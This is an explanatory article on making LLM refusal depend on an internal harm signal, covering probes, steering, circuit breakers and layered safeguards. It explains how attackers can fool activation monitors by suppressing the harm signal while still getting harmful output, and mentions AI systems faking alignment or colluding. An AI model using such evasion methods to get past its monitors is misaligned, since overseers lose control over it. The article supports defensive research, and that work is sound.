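# Refusal tied to one internal harm signal as a single point of attack

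## How a model's refusal can depend on an internal harm signal

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to refuse some requests, including those for weapons instructions or help with fraud. This training works fairly well against plain requests but much less well against disguised ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers who look inside these models have found a representation that tracks whether the model treats a piece of text as harmful (the harm signal) and another that pushes the model towards declining to answer (the refusal signal). The two often rise together, but one can rise without the other. Some defences therefore couple them by making refusal depend on the harm signal, either through training or through a rule applied while the model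 runs.

### Activations and token positions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the lists it receives and adds them to those lists. The numbers for each token at each layer are the model's activations. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) uses several models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A request of twenty tokens therefore produces about 2.6 million activations before the first word of the reply.

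The token at which activations are measured matters, because activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The last token of the user's instruction is therefore the first whose activations can reflect the whole request. Chat software then adds a few template tokens to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The last of these comes immediately before the reply.

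### Finding a direction by subtraction

A direction is a line in a model's activation space along which some concept gets stronger or weaker. Researchers usually find one with a simple method called difference of means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each set at a given layer and token position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one.

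Suppose a model had two activations per token instead of 4,096. Two harmless prompts give (1, 0) and (1, 2), with an average of (1, 1). Two harmful prompts give (4, 4) and (4, 6), with an average of (4, 5). The difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which measures how far apart the two averages lie, and dividing by that length leaves the pure direction, (0.6, 0.8). To see how far any prompt lies along the direction, multiply and add:

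score = 0.6 × (first activation) + 0.8 × (second activation)

The harmless prompts score 0.6 and 2.2, the harmful ones 5.6 and 7.2.

Moving an activation at right angles to the direction does not change its score. A prompt at (5, −2) scores 1.4, the same as the harmless average, although the two points are far apart. In a real model with 4,096 numbers per token, activations can change in the remaining 4,095 dimensions without changing the score.

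Subtraction also picks up other differences between the two sets of prompts, including whether the model is about to refuse, since it tends to refuse the harmful ones. Arditi and colleagues subtracted at the template tokens, which follow the instruction, and got a direction that controls refusal. When they added it to the activations, models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, subtracted at the last token of the instruction instead and got a direction that tracks how harmful the request is, whether or not the model refuses it. They report that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right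 angles.

### What a probe adds

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In its simplest, linear form it computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w play the part of the direction, except that the probe learns them from labelled examples. What a probe adds to a direction is a decision: if p exceeds a threshold, the system does something.

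In the example above, let w be (0.6, 0.8) and b be −3.9, the negative of the midpoint between the two averages. A new prompt at (2, 5) gets p = 0.79 and one at (3, 2) gets p = 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags the first and passes the second. At a threshold of 0.3, it would flag both.

Google uses probes of this general kind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) read activations from a middle layer over the whole prompt. They were about as accurate as prompted Gemini models but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the model has already computed the activations they use. Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scores every token as the model writes, so it can stop a reply halfway.

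The alternative to probing a model's activations is a guard classifier, a separate model that judges prompts or replies from their text. Probes are appealing partly because text can be disguised. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends keeping text filters but also monitoring activations, because activation monitors are tied to the model's own computation and in many cases can be harder to bypass.

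### Why designers want refusal to follow the harm signal

Models sometimes register a prompt as harmful and answer it anyway. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) counted such cases in a version of Llama 3 8B that skips some of its layers to save computation. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 registered as harmful at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer. Running or skipping one later layer occasionally changed the outcome, turning six refusals into harmful answers and one harmful answer into a refusal, while 170 refusals stayed unchanged. Layer-skipping had already raised this model's rate of harmful answers from 8% to 42% on one benchmark, so 62 in 200 probably overstates the problem in an intact model. The mechanism seems more general, however. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal in its late ones,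 along directions nearly at right angles.

Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), open-weight models correctly identified a harm but still gave guidance in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. But a correct verbal judgement is weak evidence that a usable harm signal is present when the model acts. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), agents that operate a phone recognised many misuse tasks as harmful when asked, but carried them out when told to. In the two models examined, safety-related neurons were much less active during execution than during judgement. Similarly, in *SEAM* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, 98.8% of harmful runs without explicit reasoning never mentioned the fact that made the action harmful. If the harm signal is weak while the model acts, tying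 refusal to it will not help much.

Ordinary refusal training may already tie refusal to the harm signal to some extent. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs in the open model OLMo-3, and found that refusal responded to the harm signal and to little else the model represents about right and wrong. Llama's refusals drew on broader moral content, and the sample was too small to draw a conclusion about Qwen. The defences below would then strengthen an existing link that varies by model family.

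### Three ways to couple them

The first way is to train the harm and refusal signals to rise together. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, which penalises a model during training when a harmful prompt fails to move its activations along both the harmfulness and refusal directions. The method applies the same penalty during training while the model is writing its reply. This makes the two signals rise together on the kinds of input that training covered, and hopefully on others, but nothing in the finished model forces a refusal when the harm signal rises.

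A rule that runs alongside the model gives a stricter dependence. A probe reads the harm signal, and past a threshold the system either blocks the reply, as in the Latent Guard that Zhao and colleagues propose, or steers it by adding the refusal direction to the activations. The condition is important. Adding the refusal direction on every prompt makes a model refuse harmless ones as well, a cost that *AlphaSteer* (2025) describes as a basic trade-off between safety and usefulness. Lee and colleagues write their conditional version as

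h′ = h + f · α · v

where h is the activation, v the refusal direction, α the strength of the push, and f a switch. The switch is 1 if the comparison between h and a stored harm direction falls on the harmful side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little refusal training, this raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%. Those were plain prompts, with no attempt at disguise, so the figures show that the switch works and leave open how it fares against someone trying to keep it off.

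Circuit breakers, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024), do not rely on the refusal signal. Training shifts the activations that accompany harmful output away from their original values, so that a model that starts a harmful answer ends up producing a refusal or nonsense. The reasoning is that refusal training leaves harmful states intact, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. The word "coupling" fits this method least well, because it targets a whole pattern of activations instead of one direction. It still acts only when the activations resemble the harmful ones from training.

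### How studies keep score

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a human or automated judge considers harmful. *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines the rate so that the judge compares the reply with the original harmful request, because the jailbreak may have rewritten the request beyond recognition. Counting every non-refusal as a success would be easier but would inflate the rate, since a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful.

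False refusal is the refusal or blocking of a harmless request. A defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the attack success rate and the false refusal rate each mean little without the other. The corresponding measures for a probe on its own are recall, the share of harmful inputs it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the probe's threshold for flagging an input raises both. A fair comparison therefore measures each probe's recall at the same false positive rate.

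The table uses invented numbers to compare a model alone with the same model with a probe set at each of two thresholds. Each setup receives 100 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless requests.

| | Jailbreak prompts flagged by the probe (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged by the probe (of 1,000) | Harmful answers delivered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused or blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
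| Model alone | – | – | 60 | 10 |
| With probe, high threshold | 70 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| With probe, low threshold | 90 | 50 | 8 | 55 |

At the high threshold, the probe has 70% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and the whole system has a 25% attack success rate and a 1.8% false refusal rate. The low threshold raises the probe's recall to 90% and its false positive rate to 5%. Either setting would flag too many harmless requests for a service that receives millions of them a day. By comparison, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations.

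The probe's 70% detection rate and the model's 60% answer rate are not enough to calculate how many harmful answers get through. The model alone answers 60% of the jailbreak prompts and the probe misses 30%, so if the two failed independently, harmful answers to about 18% of the prompts would get through. Here the figure is 25%, because the probe's misses fall disproportionately on prompts that the model would have answered. Xu and colleagues also point out that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses. One may lower the harm signal while the other leaves it unchanged.

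### What the attacker can see

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can read every activation, including the harm signal, and calculate how a small change to the input would move it. This attacker can also use an embedding-space attack, which alters the numerical vectors fed to the model instead of its text. An attacker at the second level sees output scores but no internals. If a detector guards the system, the detector's score is the one that matters, because it shows whether one attempt came closer than the last. An attacker at the third level sees only replies and learns little more from each attempt than whether it worked.

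Anyone can have the first kind of access to a model whose weights are public, while the user of a hosted service normally has the third. Someone running a public model on their own machine can leave out a separate probe, so attacks on probes by people who have the weights are best read as worst-case tests of hosted systems. At every level of access, Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker knows the system's design. An attack that uses this knowledge is a targeted attack (papers usually call it adaptive).

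If refusal isn't tied to the harm signal, a jailbreak can succeed by lowering the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high. Coupling the two is meant to prevent this. An attacker then needs activations that look harmless to whatever reads them but still produce the harmful answer. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) sets out these two goals. Whether an attacker can achieve both at once depends on whether the model needs its harm signal to write something harmful. If it does, suppressing the signal should degrade the answer, making coupling a strong defence. Otherwise, coupling may make the model's refusals depend on a single quantity that an attacker can learn to change. Further safeguards, such as a second probe or a guard classifier that reads the text, would reduce that weakness only to the extent that they catch inputs that fool the harm signal.

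## What theory says about one deciding signal and about several safeguards

The worry that a harm signal gives attackers a single target combines three claims:

- Hiding harm from the signal is enough to get an answer.
- Realistic attackers can find inputs that hide it.
- A coupled model is easier to attack than an uncoupled one.

Each can be true without the others. An attacker may keep the harm signal low and still get a refusal, because something else in the system also triggers one. A coupled model may have a weakness at its harm signal and still be harder to attack than before coupling, if the old weakness was larger.

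How developers build the system determines whether an attacker can get a harmful reply just by keeping the harm signal low. That is enough if the model has no refusal training and a rule refuses only when the signal passes a threshold. If the rule is added to a model that already refuses harmful requests, the attacker has to get past both. Chua and colleagues found that the harm signal often rises again while a model writes a harmful reply, even if it was low after the prompt. If the system keeps checking the signal during the reply, the attacker has to keep it low throughout.

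### When fooling the signal also spoils the answer

Whether attackers can find such inputs depends on whether a model can produce harmful output without its harm signal. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* describes two extremes. In one, only activations that align with a single harmfulness direction can lead to harmful output, so fooling a linear probe on that direction also makes the attack fail. In the other, many regions of activation space lead to harmful output, and the probe covers only some of them.

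In the two-number example from the previous section, the midpoint between harmless and harmful scores was 3.9. Suppose the model writes harmful answers only from activations that score above 3.9. Then a probe with its threshold at 3.9 catches every attack that could work. Now suppose the model can also write a harmful answer from the point (5, −2), which scores only 1.4. An attacker who reaches that point gets past the probe and gets the answer. The probe is equally accurate on ordinary harmful prompts in both cases, so a designer can't tell from high accuracy on a standard test which kind of model they have. To find out, they have to push the signal down and check whether the model still writes the harmful answer.

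Real models could easily fall between these extremes. Suppressing the signal might make the model's answer less accurate without preventing it, and the defence would then help more on hard tasks than on easy ones. The attacker's access also matters. Someone with the weights can use an embedding-space attack to reach activations that no text would produce. Obfuscated activations may therefore exist in a model but be out of reach for most of its users, who can only enter text.

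An attacker may also benefit from a gap in the signal that they did not create. Chua and colleagues note that their training strengthens a recognition signal the model already has and does not build a new one. Coupling-based defenses "lose their anchor" when a disguised request never registers as harmful in either the prompt or the reply.

### A hundred attacks under four rules

Coupled and uncoupled models can be compared on a hypothetical set of 100 attacks. Of these, 30 push only the refusal signal below the level that triggers a refusal, 20 push only the harm signal below that level, 10 do both and 40 do neither. Chua and colleagues found jailbreaks of the first three kinds, but the proportions here are invented.

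| What decides | Attacks that succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal signal alone | 30 that lower refusal only, 10 that lower both | 40 |
| The harm signal alone | 20 that lower harm only, 10 that lower both | 30 |
| Either signal triggers refusal | 10 that lower both | 10 |
| Refusal signal, after training that makes the two fall together | 30, 20 and 10 | up to 60 |

Coupling can cut the number of successful attacks from 40 to 10 or raise it to as many as 60, depending on which signal affects the other and in which direction. If a high harm signal raises the refusal signal, the 30 attacks that lower only refusal stop working. If a low harm signal lowers the refusal signal, the 20 attacks that lower only harm can also succeed, though some may still fail because the effect is too weak to take the refusal signal below its threshold.

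Chua and colleagues want activation along either direction to trigger refusal, so that an attacker has to suppress both. But their training penalty has a separate term for each signal, so it doesn't determine how one signal responds when a new kind of input lowers the other. Only experiments can show whether a model trained this way behaves more like the third or the fourth row of the table.

If a developer leaves the model unchanged and adds an external probe that can block replies but can't release them, the system can't become easier to attack. The combined system refuses everything the model would have refused, plus whatever the probe catches, so any attack that beats it would also have beaten the model alone. This guarantee no longer holds if the developer comes to trust the probe and relaxes the model's own refusal training, which moves the system from the third row towards the second.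 It also doesn't cover training-based coupling, because training changes the model, and it may stop refusing inputs it once refused.

These counts all assume a fixed list of attacks. If the harm signal alone decides whether a system refuses, attackers would soon drop the 70 attacks that fail and produce more like the 30 that work. The low total of 30 would then be a poor measure of how hard the next attack is to find.

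### The case for layers

Letting either signal trigger refusal is a small example of defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. The usual picture of it comes from accident research. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article on medical mishaps, compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". Holes normally cause harm only when those in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

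The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how AI developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring to limit the effect of any one failure. The group's 2026 report illustrates this approach with a Swiss cheese diagram, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

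*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the probability of harm is 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique.

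Nobody could confirm the smaller figure by testing, because showing with 95% confidence that joint failures occur less than once in ten billion attempts would take about 30 billion attempts without one. Working at NASA, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability levels required of aircraft software. A figure like one in ten billion therefore mostly reflects the assumption of independence used to calculate it.

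Two results hold under weaker assumptions. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed architecture for AI guardrails, proves that a set of safeguards which must all fail never fails more often than its best member, however correlated the failures are. The other result concerns a common cause, an event that can disable every safeguard at once. If that event has probability γ, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently with probabilities ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then

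joint failure ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · ε₁ · ε₂ · …

If a shared cause defeats all ten of Dung and Mai's techniques in 1% of cases, the bound rises from one in ten billion to slightly more than one in a hundred. An eleventh technique with the same vulnerability would barely change it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, likewise warns that a small common cause can dominate the failure probability when the separate probabilities are small. Reason's article gives the example of Chernobyl, where the operators switched off successive safety systems, so a single course of action opened holes in several slices.

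### How correlation changes joint failure

For two safeguards, one formula covers everything between independence and complete overlap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past each safeguard, and let ρ be the correlation between the two failures. Then

joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Eslamimehr gives this formula, and so does *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). The first term is the joint failure rate if the safeguards failed independently, and the second adds the effect of their failing on the same inputs.

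If two safeguards fail with probabilities p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.1, and their failures are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. At ρ = 0.5, that probability is four times as high, at 0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08. A correlation of 0.5 is within the measured range for pairs of jailbreak safeguards, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites as 0.30 to 0.75.

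Layering still helps at ρ = 0.5, but how much depends on which safeguard is already in place. Adding the stronger safeguard to the weaker one cuts the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.08. Adding the weaker one to the stronger one cuts it only from 0.1 to 0.08. If the two failed independently, the combined rate would be 0.02.

In this example ρ can't exceed about 0.67 (0.08/0.12), because the joint failure rate can't exceed 0.1, the failure rate of the better safeguard. At that limit, every attack that gets past the better safeguard also gets past the weaker one, so the weaker one adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that ρ can reach 1 only when the two failure rates are equal. A correlation of 0.6 can therefore mean almost complete redundancy for one pair of safeguards and a fair amount of useful disagreement for another.

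The formula also applies to the 100 attacks if each signal is treated as a safeguard. Attacks lower the refusal signal in 40 cases, the harm signal in 30 and both in 10, compared with the 12 expected if the signals were independent. The correlation is slightly negative, about −0.09, which is why a rule that uses either signal does so well. In the worst case, training that makes the signals fall together causes attacks to lower both in the same 60 cases. The correlation is then 1, and the model has one safeguard instead of two partly independent ones.

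The formula only describes safeguards that judge the same input side by side. Deployed safeguards often run in sequence, and one that rewrites a prompt changes the input to the next one. The formula also applies only when both failures involve the same input. If an attacker finds one prompt that beats the probe and a different prompt that beats the guard classifier, it is still possible that neither prompt beats both.

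### False refusals add up

A system that refuses whenever any safeguard objects will refuse every harmless request that even one safeguard flags by mistake. If ten safeguards each flag 1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, the system refuses 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of them. If all ten flag the same 1%, the system refuses only that 1%. Designers therefore want safeguards that make the same mistakes on harmless requests but different mistakes on harmful ones. This is hard to arrange because safeguards that work alike tend to agree on both kinds of request.

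Alotaibi and Ahmed found that safeguards used together can refuse more harmless requests than expected from their separate rates. They measured seven safeguards one at a time and calculated a combined false refusal rate of 0.60, but the assembled system's rate was 0.83. The gap may be partly because one safeguard changes a prompt before the next one processes it.

In practice, a developer limits false refusals, and every new safeguard uses up some of that limit. Suppose the safeguards with miss rates of 0.2 and 0.1 each flag 1% of harmless requests, and the developer will accept only 1% in total. If their false alarms don't overlap, each has to be adjusted to flag only 0.5%. Suppose this raises their miss rates to 0.25 and 0.15. At ρ = 0.5, joint failure is then about 0.115, which is worse than the 0.1 the better safeguard achieves alone when it can flag the full 1%. At ρ = 0, joint failure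 would be about 0.04, and the pair would be well worth using. The example is somewhat pessimistic, because safeguards that miss the same attacks probably share some false alarms too. Still, it shows that an extra safeguard is guaranteed not to increase joint failure only if the existing ones are left unchanged.

If the system refused only when both safeguards flagged a request, there would be fewer false refusals, but an attacker would need to evade only one safeguard. With the original miss rates and ρ = 0.5, 22% of attacks would get through instead of 8%.

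### Programs that failed together

Engineers met the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Its promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

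Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of an extensively tested reference program.

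Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about 100 standard deviations above the roughly 126 expected from independent failures at the same rates. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

The shared faults came from hard parts of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one programmer overlooked a way three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second version failed, so did the first. The correlation between those two sets of failures is only about 0.4, although the overlap could not have been greater. In a preliminary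 analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, so shared teaching at one of them can't explain the faults.

Knight and Leveson had tested only one application. They wrote that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but that their result did not mean it never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described it inaccurately. Later work supports both the finding and the caution. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve language models on 224 problems. Programs from different models failed on the same tests far more often than independence predicts, and a majority vote among five of them achieved less than half the gain that independence would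 have allowed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes work by Hatton showing that several versions can be usefully more reliable than one, even without independence.

Two teams that train harm detectors separately may still have trouble with the same disguised requests, much as the students had trouble with the same geometry. But Knight and Leveson drew their test cases at random, whereas an attacker would choose requests deliberately.

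### Attackers look for what safeguards share

Perneger (2005) observes in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". In the model, holes in the safeguards open and close by chance, and an accident happens when they line up. An attacker, however, can search for holes that line up and reuse them.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) explains how the value of redundancy depends on the threat. One of its examples is the set of thirteen root name servers that the Internet uses to look up addresses. If the Internet can run on any one of them, thirteen servers in different places give excellent protection against fire and flood, because such accidents are close to independent. They also help against an attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server, since the work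 grows thirteenfold. But if all thirteen run software with the same hidden defect, an attacker who finds it can disable them all with hardly more effort than it takes to disable one.

Their mathematics concerns intrusion detectors, which watch a computer network for signs of attack. For a particular attack x, let θ_A(x) be the probability that detector A misses it and θ_B(x) the probability that detector B does. Even if the two fail independently on each particular attack, over a mixture of attacks

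probability that both miss = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates and the covariance measures how far the two detectors find the same attacks hard. Difficulty alone is thus enough to correlate their failures.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack, and detectors A and B each miss 30% of one kind and 10% of the other, with independent misses within each kind. Each detector misses 20% of attacks overall, so if their misses were also independent overall, both would miss 4%. In fact both miss 5%, the average of 0.3 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.1. If B is replaced with a detector that misses 10% of the kind A misses more often and 30% of the other, the new detector still misses 20% overall, but it and A both miss only 3% of attacks, which is less than the 4% expected under overall independence.

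Those figures assume that attacks arrive in fixed proportions, but an attacker who knows the system can send only the kind that works best. The joint miss rate of the two similar detectors then rises from 5% to 9%, while that of the complementary pair stays at 3% because both kinds of attack work equally well against it. An average over a test set is therefore a reasonable estimate of failures from random faults but can badly understate how often a determined attacker succeeds. The error is greatest when safeguards share a weakness that is rare in the test set.

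An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Littlewood and Strigini add that once attackers discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. They still consider probability useful in security, because the defender doesn't know what will come next and the attacker doesn't fully know the system.

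Designers can make safeguards differ in several ways. Separation keeps safeguards away from common causes of failure, for instance by giving them different developers or power supplies, and at best makes their failures independent. Forced diversity requires different methods, which can reduce the correlation between failures further and in principle make it negative. Tailored diversity goes furthest, by making each safeguard strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others. It also requires the most information, because designers have to know how each safeguard performs against each type of attack, not just its average performance.

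### Which alignment techniques share failure modes

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by analysis instead of measurement. They considered seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and judged which conditions threaten each technique. The conditions include an AI that pretends to share human goals from early in its training, collusion between AI systems, sudden jumps in capability, and dangerous behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

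The techniques closest to current practice share many weaknesses. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model grades another's answers, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, are vulnerable to the same six of the seven conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to all of those six except collusion. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a common training process and to the shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

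Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which Dung and Mai think could expose a system that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering reads or changes a model's internal representations, and it includes circuit breakers. It is vulnerable to such pretence but not to most of the conditions that threaten debate. Dangerous generalisation threatens both, as it does every technique on the list except Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing its own goals.

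These are judgements about what could go wrong, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "exemplary and not exhaustive". It is inconsistent about iterated amplification, which builds stronger systems by having a human break tasks into parts. The table marks the technique as free of deception and collusion, but the text treats both as possible problems. More importantly for jailbreaks, the table covers ways of aligning a model and leaves out filters on prompts and replies. It also can't be used to calculate ρ, because two techniques may both be open to sudden jumps in capability and still fail in different cases.

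Outside the grid, Dung and Mai write that representation engineering might fail if behaviours that matter for safety have no stable internal representation. Attacks on the harm signal depend on a similar condition, and the lack of a stable representation would affect several probes of the same model at once.

Their advice on research priorities applies more easily. They argue that a technique with unusual failure modes often deserves priority over a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as existing techniques. The joint-failure formula supports this. If a safeguard misses 20% of attacks, adding one that misses 10%, at a correlation of 0.5, leaves 8% getting through, while adding an independent one that misses 20% leaves 4%. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that the two best intrusion detectors are not necessarily the best pair.

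### Choosing a partner for the harm signal

In the 100-attack example, 30 attacks succeed when the harm signal alone decides whether the model refuses. Suppose a developer adds a second safeguard that would also miss 30 of the 100 on its own. The benefit depends on which 30 it misses. If it misses the same 30, all of them still succeed. If its misses are independent of the harm signal's, about nine attacks succeed. If it catches every attack that lowers the harm signal, none succeed.

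A second probe on the same direction would probably come close to the worst of these results, since whatever lowers one score lowers the other. A guard classifier has a better chance of failing independently because it does not depend on the protected model's activations, but this is far from assured. Eslamimehr warns that safeguards that share training data, base models, definitions of harm or infrastructure fail together. A disguise that keeps a request from registering as harmful in one model may well do the same in another. A classifier that reads the reply may do better than one that reads the prompt, if the harmful content appears undisguised in the reply.

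*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* describes how a cooling failure in a particle detector may show up in the flow, the pressure or the temperature, and a separate safety system can then cut the power. Three thermometers in the same place would protect the detector less well because they would all measure the same thing. The equivalent for a language model would be safeguards that detect harm through different evidence, chosen by testing them on the attacks that already get past the harm signal.

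## Experiments that read and alter the harm and refusal signals

In the hypothetical 100 attacks, the model was assumed to have one harm signal and one refusal signal. The idea that a single direction could govern refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who found such a direction in each of 13 chat models. The direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, since suppressing it made models answer harmful requests and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

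Researchers often treated the refusal direction as a measure of how harmful a request is. If that were right, there would be no separate harm and refusal signals to couple, and any attack that lowered the refusal signal would also lower the harm signal.

### Recognising harm and declining to answer

To test this, Zhao and colleagues sorted plain instructions into four groups by whether each was harmful and whether the model refused it. When the model behaved as trained, its activations formed two clusters, one for harmful instructions it refused and one for harmless instructions it accepted. The model's mistakes were the informative cases, because a harmful instruction that it accepted could fall in either cluster.

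At the last token of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse. Accepted harmful instructions were closer to refused harmful ones, and wrongly refused harmless instructions were closer to accepted harmless ones. At the last template token, just before the reply, the activations grouped by refusal instead. The model has read the whole instruction by both positions, so the difference can't be due to it having read more of the request.

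On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, while the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak but not others. This fits the finding by Chua and colleagues that jailbreaks can lower either signal.

Clusters show only that activations and behaviour are correlated. Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations can show that the activations affect behaviour. But adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone doesn't show what the harmfulness direction does. It might change how the model classes the request, which then leads the model to refuse, or it might simply be a second refusal direction.

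Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities with what they call a reply inversion task. They told the model what a user wanted to do and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Judging the request harmful should therefore lead the model to answer "Certainly", whereas a tendency to refuse should push it towards "No". Their two worked examples gave the following results.

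| What the user wants to make | Answer without steering | Answer after steering along the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction to the cake request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". This is good evidence that the direction alters the judgement itself, because a direction that only produced refusals would have left the answer at "No".

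The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret. In the cake example, an unchanged "No" could mean that the direction had no effect or that it pushed towards an answer the model was already giving. The bomb example is more useful because adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". Taken literally, this means the model now classed bomb-making as harmless. Zhao and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the direction triggers words that express refusal. But "No" here answers the question instead of declining to answer it, so the direction may control something shallower than a decision to refuse.

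### A detector built on the harm signal

Zhao and colleagues propose Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by which of the two clusters its activations fall in. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against the model Qwen2, it reached 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's eight-billion-parameter guard classifier. The two were closer on other kinds of jailbreak. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

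Every persuasion prompt in that comparison was harmful, so accuracy on them is the same as recall, and Latent Guard missed a quarter of them. The prompts were chosen because they got past the model's refusal, and nobody had designed them to lower the harm signal. The result shows that the signal often persists when an argument overcomes refusal, but it gives little evidence about attacks that try to lower the signal itself.

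The harm signal seems to hold up well when training removes refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed the signal. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found much the same in 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model without chat training, a chat model, and a version of the chat model with the refusal direction removed.

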